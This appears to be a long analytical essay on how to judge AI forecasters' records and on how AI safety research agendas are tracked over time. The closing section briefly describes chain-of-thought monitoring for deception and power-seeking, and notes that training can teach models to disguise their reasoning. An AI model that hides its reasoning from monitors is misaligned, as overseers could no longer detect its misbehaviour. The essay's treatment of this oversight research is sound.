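Even if an organiser fixes the wording of a question in advance, the thing it refers to can change. The AI Digest survey included four questions on whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. OpenAI replaced the rating system in April 2025. Two of the questions, on cybersecurity and on models acting autonomously, had already resolved as yes. Binksmith and colleagues announced in May that they could not resolve the other two, on persuasion and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

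The organisers later resolved the weapons question as yes after all, because a newer OpenAI model seemed to meet the original definition. This was a reasonable reading, but it changed the result. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for weapons. Their Brier score is 0.14 with the weapons question cancelled but 0.26 with it counted as yes, which is slightly worse than answering 50% each time. An organiser who knows the forecasts can change who looks good by choosing which questions to cancel, so someone who hasn't seen the forecasts should make that decision.

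The tests also changed. A July 2025 update changed most of OSWorld's tasks, and the final RE-Bench score covered only five of its seven problems. Murphy and colleagues disclosed that they had dropped a question about the use of AI in schools because so many panellists had misread it.

A summary of forecasts can mislead even when the question was clear. FRI asked its panel when an AI would outscore the group of superforecasters from 2024 that serves as the standard on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert 2030. FRI's blog post called superforecasters the most bullish group. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected that many superforecasters expected an early win for AI because they thought the test favoured AI.

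Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the comparison, and its claim that humans still led is out of date. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that the best systems were statistically level with superforecasters. But one of the superforecasters' complaints has some merit. FRI tests several AI systems every two weeks, and one may eventually pass by luck. A question that settles at the first pass is therefore decided by the best of many attempts. If 20 systems each had an independent 5% chance of a lucky pass, the chance of at least one would be 64%.

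### A full scorecard and a page of successes

The State of AI Report has published both a complete list of its forecasts and a selection of the best, so readers can measure the effect of selection. The selection, *The Calls We Got Right*, contains 11 forecasts, of which 10 were correct and one was partly correct.

| | Complete scorecard | Page of successes |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 33 | 10 |
| Partial hits | 13 | 1 |
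| Misses | 23 | 0 |
| Hit rate | 48% | 91% |

A hit had a 30% chance of appearing on the second page, compared with 3% for any other forecast. The publisher discloses the selection in the page's title, and the text gives the overall hit rate of 48% and mentions the full scorecard. Someone who saw only the 11 forecasts, for instance because a journalist had copied them, could not work out that rate.

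The complete list also lets readers check the grades, which the publisher gives itself. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* gives a reason for each verdict, and some of the hits are generous. One forecast was that a small model would match the best result on a standard image test with a tenth of the parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. The model counted as a hit scored 89.53% against 90.88%, with about a fifth of the parameters. Another forecast was that an AI-generated song would reach the top ten of an American chart or a Spotify list of the year's top hits. The evidence for that hit includes a song that reached number 27 in Germany. Counting both as misses would lower the hit rate only from 48% to 45%.

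The State of AI Report promises never to edit a forecast's wording after publication, but its scorecard shows at least one apparent exception. A 2023 forecast predicted that a large AI company would acquire a maker of inference chips, which run trained AI models. According to a note on the scorecard, the following year's edition "broadened" this to "acquires or builds". The publisher then graded the forecast as a hit. The note is public, but an archive run by someone else would have prevented the change.

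The annual schedule can also lead the publisher to grade a forecast before its outcome is known. The 2026 edition came out before the November elections, but one of the forecasts due for grading was that opposition to data centres would sway some of them. The publisher graded it partial because opposition had become a campaign issue but the results were unknown. Leaving the forecast open for another month would have been safer. Half of the ten forecasts from 2025 received a partial grade, compared with 8 of the 59 before them, so the hit rate for that year is 20% if partial grades get no credit and 45% if they get half credit.

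Metaculus also publishes results that are unfavorable to AI forecasting programs, or bots. It runs regular contests between bots and ten professional human forecasters, with questions on many subjects. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a score below zero means that the humans won. A team of the ten best bots scored −11.3 and −8.9 in the last two quarters of 2024, −17.7 and −20.03 in the first two of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer. The two 2026 scores are too close to zero to show that either side was better.

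The whole series shows that the bots fell further behind before they caught up. The same article gives a score of −12.08 for a team of all 274 bots. Anyone who looked only at the ten best would think that AI forecasters in general had matched professionals.

### Whose scores are public

Most of this work rates groups rather than individuals. FRI's accuracy results for the 2022 tournament compare superforecasters, experts and the public, and sort participants into quarters without naming them. The expert panel's reports give medians for each group and profession. Twelve people from TIME magazine's lists of the 100 most influential people in AI have joined the panel, but readers can't tell from a group median which of them forecasts well.

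Metaculus ranks individuals, usually by username. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduces a leaderboard from August 2026 on which a bot called laertes was first and a person called benshindel was second. Readers can follow a forecaster's record for years, and the forecaster can't remove bad seasons from it, but readers may not be able to connect the username with anyone they have heard of.

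The AI Digest survey comes closest to a public test of known forecasters, because respondents could choose to be named on its leaderboard. The AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra came third and the forecaster Peter Wildeford fourteenth. Cotra explained on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she had registered her predictions on 13 December 2024, so she did well without knowing about o3. Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st overall but eighth among the 138 people who answered before o3 was announced, which is the fairer comparison.

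Cotra and Wildeford had made their forecasts public by May 2025, so they could not have waited to see how well they scored before doing so. Others stayed anonymous, including Eli Lifland, who did so because he was deciding how to settle and score the questions. That was sensible, but it means readers can't use the survey to judge one of the best-known forecasters in the field. The organisers repeated the survey for 2026, with questions that run to the end of the year.

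Heads of AI companies are missing from all these comparisons. Murphy and colleagues contrast their panel with company leaders who predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The median expert expected slower progress than these leaders did. But the leaders did not answer the same questions as the panel, and their views come from public statements that rarely include a probability, so readers can't calculate a Brier score for any of them.

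Members of the expert panel can publish their own forecasts, as Todd has done. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it reached 40% a year early. He gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, which he calls "woefully off". He is unusually frank about his errors, but he published the comparison after seeing how most of the forecasts had turned out. FRI holds the dated originals, so it could check whether his list is complete. It could do the same for any other panellist who agreed in advance to have their score published.

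## Telling skill from luck among forecasters who became known

Even a complete and fairly graded record can mislead a reader who noticed the forecaster only because the record was good. In a large enough group of forecasters, someone will do very well by guessing and will get more attention than those who guessed badly.

### Nine right out of ten

Suppose 1,000 people with no skill each make ten forecasts at even odds. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers. One pattern has ten right and ten patterns have nine right, so each person's chance of getting nine or more is 11/1,024, or 1.1%. About 11 people will reach that score by luck, and their next forecasts will be right half the time.

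Now suppose 5% of the 1,000 are skilled and get 80% of their forecasts right. A skilled person has a 38% chance of getting nine or more right, so about 19 of the 50 skilled people will do it, along with about 10 of the 950 guessers. Roughly 65% of the people with a top score are then skilled. On new forecasts, the top scorers as a group can expect a hit rate of

0.648 × 80% + 0.352 × 50% = 69%

although they have been right 92% of the time so far.

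If only 1% of the crowd is skilled, about 4 skilled people and 11 guessers get nine or more right. The skilled share of this group falls to 26%, and the group's expected future hit rate falls to 58%. A record of nine right out of ten therefore deserves much less trust in this crowd than in the first.

Statisticians deal with this by shrinkage, which pulls an extreme record toward the group average in proportion to how much of it luck could explain. If 5% of forecasters are skilled, the whole group averages 51.5%, and the top scorers, who are about 41 percentage points ahead, can expect to keep about 44% of that lead. If 1% are skilled, the top scorers can expect to keep about 18% of their lead.

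A longer record needs less shrinkage. If only 1% of a crowd is skilled and everyone makes 20 forecasts, 91% of the people who get at least 18 right are skilled. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* reports that psychological traits help predict who will be accurate when little else is known, but that past performance becomes the better predictor as results accumulate. In Tetlock's tournaments, the correlation between a superforecaster's accuracy in one year and the next was about 0.65, and about 70% of the first year's superforecasters kept that status. Forecasting skill therefore exists and lasts, but few AI commentators have made nearly as many scorable forecasts as regular tournament participants.

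Shrinkage normally leaves the order of forecasters unchanged, so the person with the best record is still expected to do best. Liu and Tsay (2023), in *A normative theory of luck*, describe an exception. Among 8,297 acts in the American music charts from 1980 to 2008, those with a top-20 hit reached only about 40th to 45th place on average with their next single. Acts that had peaked between 22nd and 30th did better. Word of mouth can turn a little early luck into a huge hit, so the biggest hits depend most on luck. A forecaster's fame can grow in the same way, as one success leads to interviews and a larger audience. But fame does not make the next forecast come true, so the chart findings apply more to forecasters' fame than to their accuracy.

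### Forecasts that share a cause

The example assumes the ten forecasts are independent, which AI forecasts rarely are. Someone who expects fast progress may predict higher test scores, more revenue, more data centres and higher electricity demand. If progress is fast, most of these predictions come true together.

The table below shows how the group of people who get all ten forecasts right changes when those forecasts depend on fewer than ten separate causes. As before, 50 of the 1,000 people are skilled. They judge each cause correctly 80% of the time, and the others guess.

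| Separate causes | Skilled people with ten right | Guessers with ten right | Skilled share | Expected hit rate on new causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 85% | 76% |
| 5 | 16 | 30 | 36% | 61% |
| 2 | 32 | 238 | 12% | 54% |
| 1 | 40 | 475 | 8% | 52% |

With a single cause, a perfect record is worth no more than one correct call. Real forecasts usually overlap only in part. If every pair of results has a correlation of ρ, the average of n results is as reliable as the average of

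n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten forecasts and a correlation of 0.3, that is 2.7.

### Why a bold success can point to a poor forecaster

Jerker Denrell showed in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) that a risky practice can seem to improve performance when people study only surviving companies, even if it has no effect on average. The same could happen with commentators. If 100 cautious commentators all score 50 out of 100 for accuracy, and half of 100 bold ones score 80 while the other half score 20, both groups average 50. But if audiences abandon everyone who scores below 40, the remaining bold commentators average 80, and boldness seems to improve accuracy.

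Krakovsky (2004) reports that Denrell had the idea at a seminar about people who had founded several companies. The speaker praised them for persisting after failures and winning over sceptics. Denrell thought people would need the same traits to fail spectacularly. Someone who warned about AI for years despite ridicule showed persistence, but so did people who devoted their careers to technologies that never arrived. Finding the failures does not fully solve the problem, because people tend to call a risk visionary if it worked and reckless if it did not.

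Denrell's later work with Christina Fang, *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, concerns individual forecasters. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains the mechanism. Extreme outcomes are rare, so a forecaster who weighs all the evidence seldom predicts one, while a forecaster who overreacts to a few signals often does. If five of 100 quarters have extreme outcomes, a careful forecaster might predict two and be right once, making five errors (one false alarm and four missed events). A forecaster who predicts an extreme outcome in 60 quarters chosen at random will, on average, catch three of the five but make 59 errors, and anyone who counts only the successes will prefer this forecaster.

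Denrell and Fang tested this on the Wall Street Journal's panel of economists, using forecasts from mid-2002 to mid-2005. They counted a forecast as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the panel's average. Economists who more often made extreme forecasts when the outcome was also extreme tended to have larger average errors, with a correlation of 0.53. Denrell (2013) reports in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* that the economist with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, missed the actual figures by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others.

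The evidence is limited to three years of data on one panel, and the worst analyst is a single case. The correlation is also partly automatic, since anyone who makes many extreme forecasts will have more extreme successes and larger errors. This limits how widely the result applies. An extreme success is a warning sign because it suggests that the person makes many wild forecasts, but a reader who can see the whole record can count those forecasts directly.

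Denrell even concludes that successful bold predictions "don't signal the competence of the predictor at all". That is too strong for AI forecasting. The economists on the panel who stayed near the consensus were the most accurate, so straying from it was usually a mistake. But the consensus on AI test scores has repeatedly been too low, and some people who strayed from it were closer to the truth.

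Still, the disposition that leads a forecaster to make a bold correct prediction can also lead to bold wrong ones. Cochrane (2014) quotes an example from Tetlock's research, in which experts who foresaw the break-up of Yugoslavia also wrongly expected civil war in Hungary and Romania. Journalists often ask such people for further forecasts anyway. Lerch and colleagues list a 2010 Bloomberg headline about how the experts who had predicted the economic crisis expected the recovery to go.

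### Matthews's case for trusting a community

In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews attended an effective altruism conference and was dismayed at how much people talked about the dangers of AI. He wrote an article for Vox arguing that this speculation could distract the movement from helping poor people and animals. Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, says he was wrong and that he now trusts the people who predicted transformative AI "much, much more".

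Matthews names three people he met there. Chris Olah more or less founded mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, and later co-founded Anthropic. Amanda Askell became responsible for the personality of Anthropic's Claude models. Buck Shlegeris founded Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Matthews says all three bet their careers on AI becoming hugely important when most mainstream institutions were ignoring the possibility.

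His argument is better than a list of famous friends because he admits an error in print, and the people he now credits disagreed with him at the time. In 2015 OpenAI did not exist and nobody had invented the transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, so they could not simply have followed a visible trend. He claims only that they were right to take the possibility seriously, and acknowledges that they disagreed about much else.

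Matthews also cites more recent forecasts. Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, whose judgement on AI he trusts, did very well in AI Digest's survey about 2025. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure in 2026. Matthews says the actual figure is on course for $650–700 billion, which would make the projection 20–26% too low, although many readers had thought Aschenbrenner's expectations far too high.

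The survey supports Matthews less directly than Cotra's and Wildeford's high rankings suggest. According to Epoch AI, most respondents came through AI Digest's own channels, so the two mostly beat people who shared their concerns about AI. Their high ranks can't show that this group forecasts better than outsiders. The survey also had only 11 questions, five of them about test scores that tend to rise together.

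The median respondent is a better test of Matthews's claim, and predicted most of the test scores well but revenue and public concern badly. The 2022 tournament adds some support, since its experts came closer than superforecasters on AI. Together, these results are reasonable evidence that people who study AI risk are good at predicting AI test scores a year or two ahead, but weaker evidence about how well they predict revenue, politics or the distant future.

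### Who else was in the room

Judging the community from 2015 onward would require a list of the people at the conference and a record of what each of them expected. Nobody appears to have published such a record. Matthews remembers seven people by name: Olah, Askell, Shlegeris and the four members of a panel on AI (Nick Bostrom, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the author Nate Soares and Elon Musk). He says he has forgotten others. People are more likely to remember a conversation with a stranger who later became famous, so his list over-represents those whose careers went well.

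Career success is also different from a correct forecast. Matthews notes that Askell and Shlegeris had not yet moved to AI safety full-time in 2015. Someone could have held exactly Olah's view of AI, spent ten years on a project that led nowhere, and never appeared in an essay. Members of this community also helped start leading AI companies, so they partly caused the progress they had expected, which makes their foresight harder to separate from their influence.

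The community also didn't share a single forecast, so trusting it doesn't tell a reader whether to believe Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. In a 2021 debate, Yudkowsky expected life to look fairly normal until AI changed it very suddenly. Christiano expected growth to accelerate smoothly, and he predicted that Yudkowsky would do badly on questions about AI profits, spending and breaks in existing trends. Christiano offered to bet on almost anything. Yudkowsky replied that they might well agree about the next few years, in which case near-term results would be little evidence of which of them was right.

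The Extropians, an online group of libertarian technology enthusiasts in the 1990s, let us judge part of the same tradition over a longer period. Prominent members included Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist who later argued with Yudkowsky about how suddenly AI would advance. By 1996 the group had discussed much of what people now say about AI and human extinction, which counts in its favour.

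In 1995 seven Extropians estimated when various technologies would arrive. They included Eric Drexler, known for his work on molecular machines, and Nick Szabo, known for early ideas about digital money. The technologies included indefinite human lifespans and self-reproducing machines that could consume asteroids, neither of which exists today. Matthews himself cites Maxwell Tabarrok's review of the Extropians' record as an example of this kind of speculation "going badly wrong".

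These forecasts should lower a reader's trust in reasoning from first principles about distant technology. They are much weaker evidence about any individual at the 2015 conference, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky are not known to have been among the seven, and the technologies have little to do with language models. But someone who credits the community for what a few members foresaw about AI should also count against it what other members got wrong about ageing and space, because otherwise they are defining the community by who turned out to be right.

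### Cotra's two records

Cotra's accurate forecasts for 2025 look different alongside her 2020 report, written while she worked at Open Philanthropy, on when AI might transform the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Known as the biological anchors report, it gave a median date in the early 2050s. It used comparisons with the human brain and with evolution to estimate how much computing power it would take to train such an AI. It then estimated when someone could afford that much, given falling hardware prices, rising budgets and better algorithms.

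That date is decades away, so nobody can score the forecast yet, but it now looks much too late. Cotra herself had moved to an earlier date before ChatGPT appeared. One explanation is that the report's model was roughly right except for its estimate of how quickly algorithms were improving, which relied on the only available study, whose figure was too low.

A critic suspected that social pressure had also pulled the estimate toward a respectable date. Cotra's update listed about five changes that brought the date forward, and none of them was a simple increase in the rate of algorithmic progress. The original model therefore had other places where reasonable choices would have produced an earlier date, which weakens the idea that a single unlucky number explains the error. This doesn't prove that social pressure influenced those choices, and such influence would be hard to test for.

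Cotra also reviewed the forecasts she made in 2024 for 2025. She had set test scores somewhat too high and revenue much too low. Her 2020 report had been too cautious about the long run. A reader could therefore think her exceptional or poor, depending on whether they saw only the survey or only the 2020 report. The two records cover different skills, and the survey is better evidence of how far to trust her on next year's test scores than on the 2040s.

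The 2020 report also gives Matthews some support. One reader of his essay recalled finding the report's timeline ludicrously optimistic, but now considered it too pessimistic. If most outsiders expected transformative AI even later or never, Cotra was wrong in the same direction, but by less.

### Grading *Situational Awareness*

Matthews writes that most of Aschenbrenner's predictions turned out right, but that depends on which ones a grader includes. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds Aschenbrenner's essay more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. By his count, eight of the predictions about technology and infrastructure had come true by May 2026. They included a shift toward models that use more computing power while answering, and electricity rather than chips becoming the main limit on American data centres. Dubach also counts eight predictions that failed,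 including a voluntary merger of AI labs, trillions of dollars from Congress, an alliance of democracies and tighter export controls.

That makes eight right out of 16, but several of the eight follow from one idea, that companies would keep building much larger AI systems and would need the power to run them. Aschenbrenner deserves credit for that idea, but the eight successes shouldn't be counted as independent. The political predictions depended on a different idea, about how governments would respond, which was mostly wrong.

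Edison (2026) reached a different score in a review written partly with AI help, which graded eight major predictions from *Situational Awareness* in June. Three were on track, two were open, two were too early to grade, and one, that open-source models would fade, was clearly wrong. If the three on track hold up, the final hit rate will be between 38% and 88%, depending on the four undecided predictions. The open predictions matter most, because the essay's central forecast was AGI by 2027.

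Revenue was also behind Aschenbrenner's forecast. He had expected an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026, and the best figure that spring was about $60 billion. In a discussion of *How did Leopold do* (2026), one reader thought an error of less than a factor of two was not bad, with months still to go. Another objected that Aschenbrenner's essay depended on an arms race between the United States and China, and saw no sign of one. A grader who weights every prediction equally would count these as equal misses, but the lack of an arms race would damage his argument far more than slow revenue.

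### The most widely cited sceptic

The same problems affect sceptics who became known. In 2026 Dan Luu's *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* examined the predictions of Zitron, a writer who argues that the AI industry is a bubble. Luu chose Zitron because he saw people cite him more than any other sceptic. The predictions that Luu could settle had generally failed.

In November 2024, for example, Zitron called Meta a dying company and said that Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow. Revenue at all three grew by 15% to 22% in 2025. He also said that Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that the company's chief executive should lose his job. Gemini had reached 750 million users by the deadline. In 2024 and 2025 he repeatedly claimed that language models could not get much better, but they did.

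Luu had seen a Reddit post mocking Zitron's record, on a forum for people who want faster AI progress, but could not tell whether its author had chosen the predictions fairly. So he asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without asking for right or wrong ones, and checked the original posts. This is better than using the Reddit list, but it is not a complete search. ChatGPT may find the most discussed predictions first, and people discuss embarrassing failures more than dull successes.

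Luu also left out predictions that nobody could disprove, and some that were almost bound to come true. Zitron had said that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money within one to two years. The Reddit post counted this as a failure because OpenAI had not collapsed, but the prediction was right because OpenAI had raised the money. Luu still excluded it, since a company with large losses has few other options. He argues that a forecaster could improve their average without showing any insight by adding safe predictions like this one. Excluding them is sensible, provided graders also exclude safe predictions by optimists, such as the prediction that AI test scores will rise next year, which by 2026 is almost as safe as Zitron's.

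Many of Zitron's failed predictions also share a cause. If models had stopped improving in 2024, several of his predictions about products, users and revenue might have come true together. Counting each miss as separate evidence therefore overstates the case against him, and the same mistake overstates the case for someone who expected fast progress and was right many times.

Zitron's confidence makes his record worse. A well-calibrated forecaster who is 99% sure has a 1% chance of being wrong. Someone who claims the same certainty but is right only 60% of the time has a 40% chance. One failed forecast therefore multiplies the odds of overconfidence versus good calibration by 40. Zitron didn't state probabilities, so Luu had to infer them from phrases such as the one about Google's chief executive. Even if Zitron was partly exaggerating for effect, those phrases are hard to read as mild doubt.

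None of this is much evidence about sceptics in general. Luu recommends the sound reasoning of a different critic of AI, who writes as whitequark and who, he says, has a much smaller audience. He quotes the security researcher Michał Zalewski, who thinks strong positions with no room for doubt attract followers, and that the attention then makes the writer more extreme. If so, the best-known sceptics, optimists and pessimists are each likely to be more extreme than the typical members of their group.

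Some of Zitron's financial predictions could still come true, but Luu argues that a collapse of OpenAI or Anthropic would not make Zitron right about what the models can do. A grader should score his financial predictions separately from his claims about the models' abilities.

### When one bold forecast counts

Defenders of famous forecasters can reply that this caution goes too far, because if someone publicly predicts a specific and unlikely event, gives reasons and turns out to be right, that is evidence of insight, however the reader heard about it.

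How strongly a correct forecast suggests skill depends on how many times more likely an informed person is to make it than a guesser. If an informed person gets even-odds questions right 80% of the time and a guesser 50%, the ratio is 1.6. On a very specific question, an informed person might succeed 20% of the time and a guesser 1%, for a ratio of 20. One correct forecast on the specific question is then about as strong evidence of skill as six or seven correct even-odds forecasts in a row.

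If enough people guess, they can produce many of the correct forecasts, even when informed people are far more likely to be right. For example, if 50 of 1,000 people are informed, and each informed person has a 20% chance of being right while each guesser has a 1% chance, about ten informed people and nine or ten guessers will succeed. A reader who meets one of these successful forecasters has about a 51% chance of having found an informed person. If only ten of the 1,000 are informed, the chance is 17%.

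The advantage disappears if guessers make many bold forecasts and informed people make few. A guesser who makes 30 forecasts, each with a 1% chance of being right, has a 26% chance of getting at least one right, higher than the informed person's 20% chance from a single forecast. A bold success then makes it slightly less likely that the forecaster is informed, as in Denrell and Fang's model. So to judge a famous success, a reader needs to know how many other bold forecasts the person made.

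A forecaster's reasons help distinguish skill from luck if they lead to further predictions that someone can check. Sung Won Sohn's visit to the jeans maker gave him a specific reason for predicting high inflation, but no reliable way to forecast the next quarter. Aschenbrenner's reasoning about computing power led to separate forecasts about investment and electricity, and both held up. Cotra's 2020 model put the date too late, but she had published her inputs, so others could work out which to change.

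In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky gave two examples of bold predictions that proved right. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, predicted that deep learning would work, and later that his company could master the game of Go. Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, predicted that making language models larger would keep improving them. Few people agreed at the time, and each man tested his idea at great expense. Both examples illustrate the defenders' point, but Yudkowsky chose them from memory, and nobody has counted the researchers who made equally bold bets on other methods and lost.

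One participant in the discussion that followed dismissed such examples because none had a probability or a score. Another complained that the first had accepted unscored examples when they made Yudkowsky look bad. A reader can reasonably accept or reject unscored examples, but has to apply the same standard whether they favor Yudkowsky or count against him.

The best test of a forecaster's skill uses only forecasts made after the reader decided to trust them, because the successes that earned that trust can't affect the result. If Matthews already trusted Cotra and Wildeford in December 2024, the survey was such a test, and both did well. He could extend it by listing everyone he now trusts and scoring all of them on the same questions, including those who go on to do badly.

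Matthews says he would once have dismissed a forecast of 30% annual economic growth but is now extremely sceptical and willing to listen. The evidence justifies a shift of about that size. The people he trusts have been right about how fast AI would improve, which makes such growth more plausible than it seemed in 2015. But growth also depends on businesses, governments and the public, whose behaviour they have forecast much less accurately.

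## Tracing safety research agendas that stopped

Mechanistic interpretability, which Chris Olah more or less founded, grew into a large field and is easy to find. Many other AI safety agendas changed their names, became part of something bigger or ended without a final paper. Judging safety research only by the agendas still running leaves these out, but counting every missing agenda as a failure is also a mistake, because some continued under another name or as part of larger efforts.

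The main record is a yearly index from Arb Research, the consultancy that graded the three science fiction writers. The first three editions are *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* (2023), *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). In the first, the reviewers complained that the field had almost no common knowledge of "what is abandoned and why, what is renamed".

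### What the yearly reviews leave out

The 2023 reviewers included an agenda if they had heard of it and at least one person had recently worked on it. In 2024 they started from the 2023 list, moved agendas without public output to a separate list, and added new ones that seemed relevant to them. They spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and about two hours in 2025.

All three editions rely on public information, which favours people who publish. The 2024 reviewers collected every post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, but reviewed only the top 100 by readers' votes and novelty. They also left out exploratory research that had no manifesto. In 2025 they tried to include early work, but admit they mostly captured problems that someone could already write a paper about. The reviews will probably never include a researcher who spends a year on an idea, finds it doesn't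 work and writes nothing.

The reviews also exclude work on policy and governance. MIRI had long worked on the theory of AI alignment, but by 2024 it had become a governance organisation and so fell outside their scope. Someone who looked only at the list of technical agendas might think MIRI had closed.

The reviewers have also searched harder over time. The 2023 edition had about 200 links, the 2024 edition about 300 and the 2025 edition about 800. Arb Research estimates that the field is growing by around 20% a year. At that rate, 200 links would grow to only about 290 in two years. Much of the remaining increase probably comes from a wider search, so an agenda that first appears in the 2025 edition may be several years old.

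Entries for one-person agendas are especially easy to get wrong or leave out. Steve Byrnes studies the brain circuits behind human social instincts, hoping that people can build something similar into AI. In 2023 the reviewers described his work wrongly in an appendix and corrected it after he commented. In 2024 they left him out until he mentioned that he had been on the previous list. If he had said nothing, a reader comparing the two editions would have concluded that his agenda had stopped.

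Errors in paper titles can have a similar effect. The 2025 edition has an entry for AE Studio, a consultancy that funds its own alignment research. A commenter who described the work as "ours" reported that the three titles listed there did not exist, although the links led to real work. The entry also cited a nonexistent critique, with a placeholder instead of a web address. The reviewers have since replaced the titles, but anyone who had copied the old ones and searched for them later might have thought the research had vanished.

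### The graveyard

Each edition has a "graveyard" of agendas that the reviewers believed were inactive. In 2023 they moved this list to a separate post, *Appendices to the live agendas*, to make the main post more readable. They put it back after a reader objected that splitting an index makes it harder to use.

An idea's presence in the graveyard does not mean it was refuted. At least eight of the 2023 entries point to a successor or to newer work on the same idea, and a few have question marks because the reviewers were unsure. The entries include debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, in the hope that true claims are easier to defend than false ones. They also include iterated amplification, in which a person repeatedly uses AI assistants to answer harder questions, and developers train the next assistant on the answers.

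According to *Appendices to the live agendas*, debate had become "Critiques and ERO" (externalised reasoning oversight). Iterated amplification had become critiques and recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems help people evaluate the work of other AI systems. Yet the 2023 review also listed current work on debate at Google DeepMind, and at Anthropic with New York University. By 2025 debate had its own entry again under its original name, with six recent outputs. Anyone who had used the 2023 graveyard as a list of failures would have counted debate as a failure.

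Externalised reasoning oversight also disappeared and came back. Researchers at Anthropic wanted language models to write out their actual reasoning, so that people could check it for signs of deception or a desire for power. The 2023 reviewers listed this as a live agenda, but a year later they moved it to the list of agendas without public output. In 2025 Arb Research listed 17 outputs and an estimated 10 to 100 full-time researchers for chain-of-thought monitoring, which also looks for misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

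That return does not vindicate every part of the original plan. The 2023 version included penalising models in training for reasoning that looked dangerous. According to the 2025 entry, monitoring works only if training does not teach models to disguise their reasoning. Judging whether the agenda was right therefore requires assessing the idea of reading a model's reasoning separately from the proposal to penalise dangerous-looking reasoning in training.

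A year without publications is weak evidence by itself that an agenda has stopped. ARC Theory, a group that tries to explain the behaviour of neural networks with formal arguments, published nothing from its main project in 2023, but the reviewers still listed it as live. Under their later 2024 rule, they would have moved it to the list of silent agendas. The group published several pieces of work in 2024.

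The graveyards also mix research ideas with teams, places and names. The 2024 one includes David Krueger's lab at Cambridge, although the same edition lists his lab at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, as active. It also includes the name of OpenAI's Superalignment team, but not the team's research agenda, which the reviewers still considered active.

### Following 18 agendas for two years

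Following the whole 2023 list would take many arbitrary decisions, because entries such as capability evaluations cover dozens of separate groups. The table below follows one complete category, theory. Most of its 18 entries describe a specific idea and name the people working on it. The coding uses these rules:

- **Active:** a later edition has a separate entry for the same agenda under much the same name.
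- **Renamed:** it has a separate entry under a new name.
- **Merged:** the idea, or work that directly continues it, appears inside a broader entry.
- **Silent:** the reviewers list it as having no public output that year.
- **Inactive:** the reviewers record that it has ended.
- **Untraced:** no later description matches it. It may have stopped, gone quiet or continued out of sight.

A researcher's name alone does not count as a match, because researchers change subjects.

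| Agenda in 2023 | Aim | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Develop a mathematical theory of agents and of what it means to align them | Active | Active |
| Open agency architecture | Have AI plan with a model of the world that people understand and can check | Merged | Merged |
| Provably safe systems | Make AI prove that its proposed actions are safe | Merged | Merged |
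| Cognitive emulation | Build AI that reasons in human-like steps | Renamed | Silent |
| Question-answer counterfactual intervals | Give AI a goal written entirely in mathematics | Active | Untraced |
| Causal foundations | Use models of cause and effect to understand agents | Active | Merged |
| Hierarchical agency | Model agents that consist of smaller agents | Active | Merged |
| Sharp left turn | Understand idealised goal-directed reasoning | Inactive | Inactive |
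| Shard theory | Model an agent's values as a collection of separate influences | Active | Merged |
| Boundaries | Define the separation between an agent and its surroundings | Active | Untraced |
| Disempowerment formalism | Define gaining and losing power precisely | Untraced | Untraced |
| Performative prediction | Remove AI's incentive to make its own predictions come true | Untraced | Untraced |
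| Understanding optimisation | Define and measure how strongly a system pursues an outcome | Active | Merged |
| Behaviour alignment theory | Predict traits such as power-seeking mathematically | Active | Active |
| ARC Theory | Explain and predict what neural networks do with formal arguments | Active | Renamed |
| Natural abstractions | Test whether different minds learn similar concepts | Active | Active |
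| Center on Long-Term Risk | Prevent catastrophic conflict involving AI systems | Active | Merged |
| Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab | Develop suitable game theory for advanced AI | Active | Merged |

The totals are:

| Status | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 12 | 3 |
| Renamed | 1 | 1 |
| Merged | 2 | 8 |
| Silent | 0 | 1 |
| Inactive | 1 | 1 |
| Untraced | 2 | 4 |

A reader who searched only for the original names would find 12 of the 18 agendas in the 2024 edition (67%) and three in the 2025 edition (17%). Following new names and mergers as well raises those counts to 15 (83%) and 12 (67%). Most of the apparent drop therefore comes from changes in how the reviewers divided up the field. Arb Research says it reorganised the 2025 list around types of solution and relied less on charismatic leaders.

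Even when a review merges two agendas, the teams may carry on much as before. In 2023 the reviewers hoped that provably safe systems would merge with the open agency architecture. A year later they put both into a single entry, which they described as a multi-team agenda "with some big differences".

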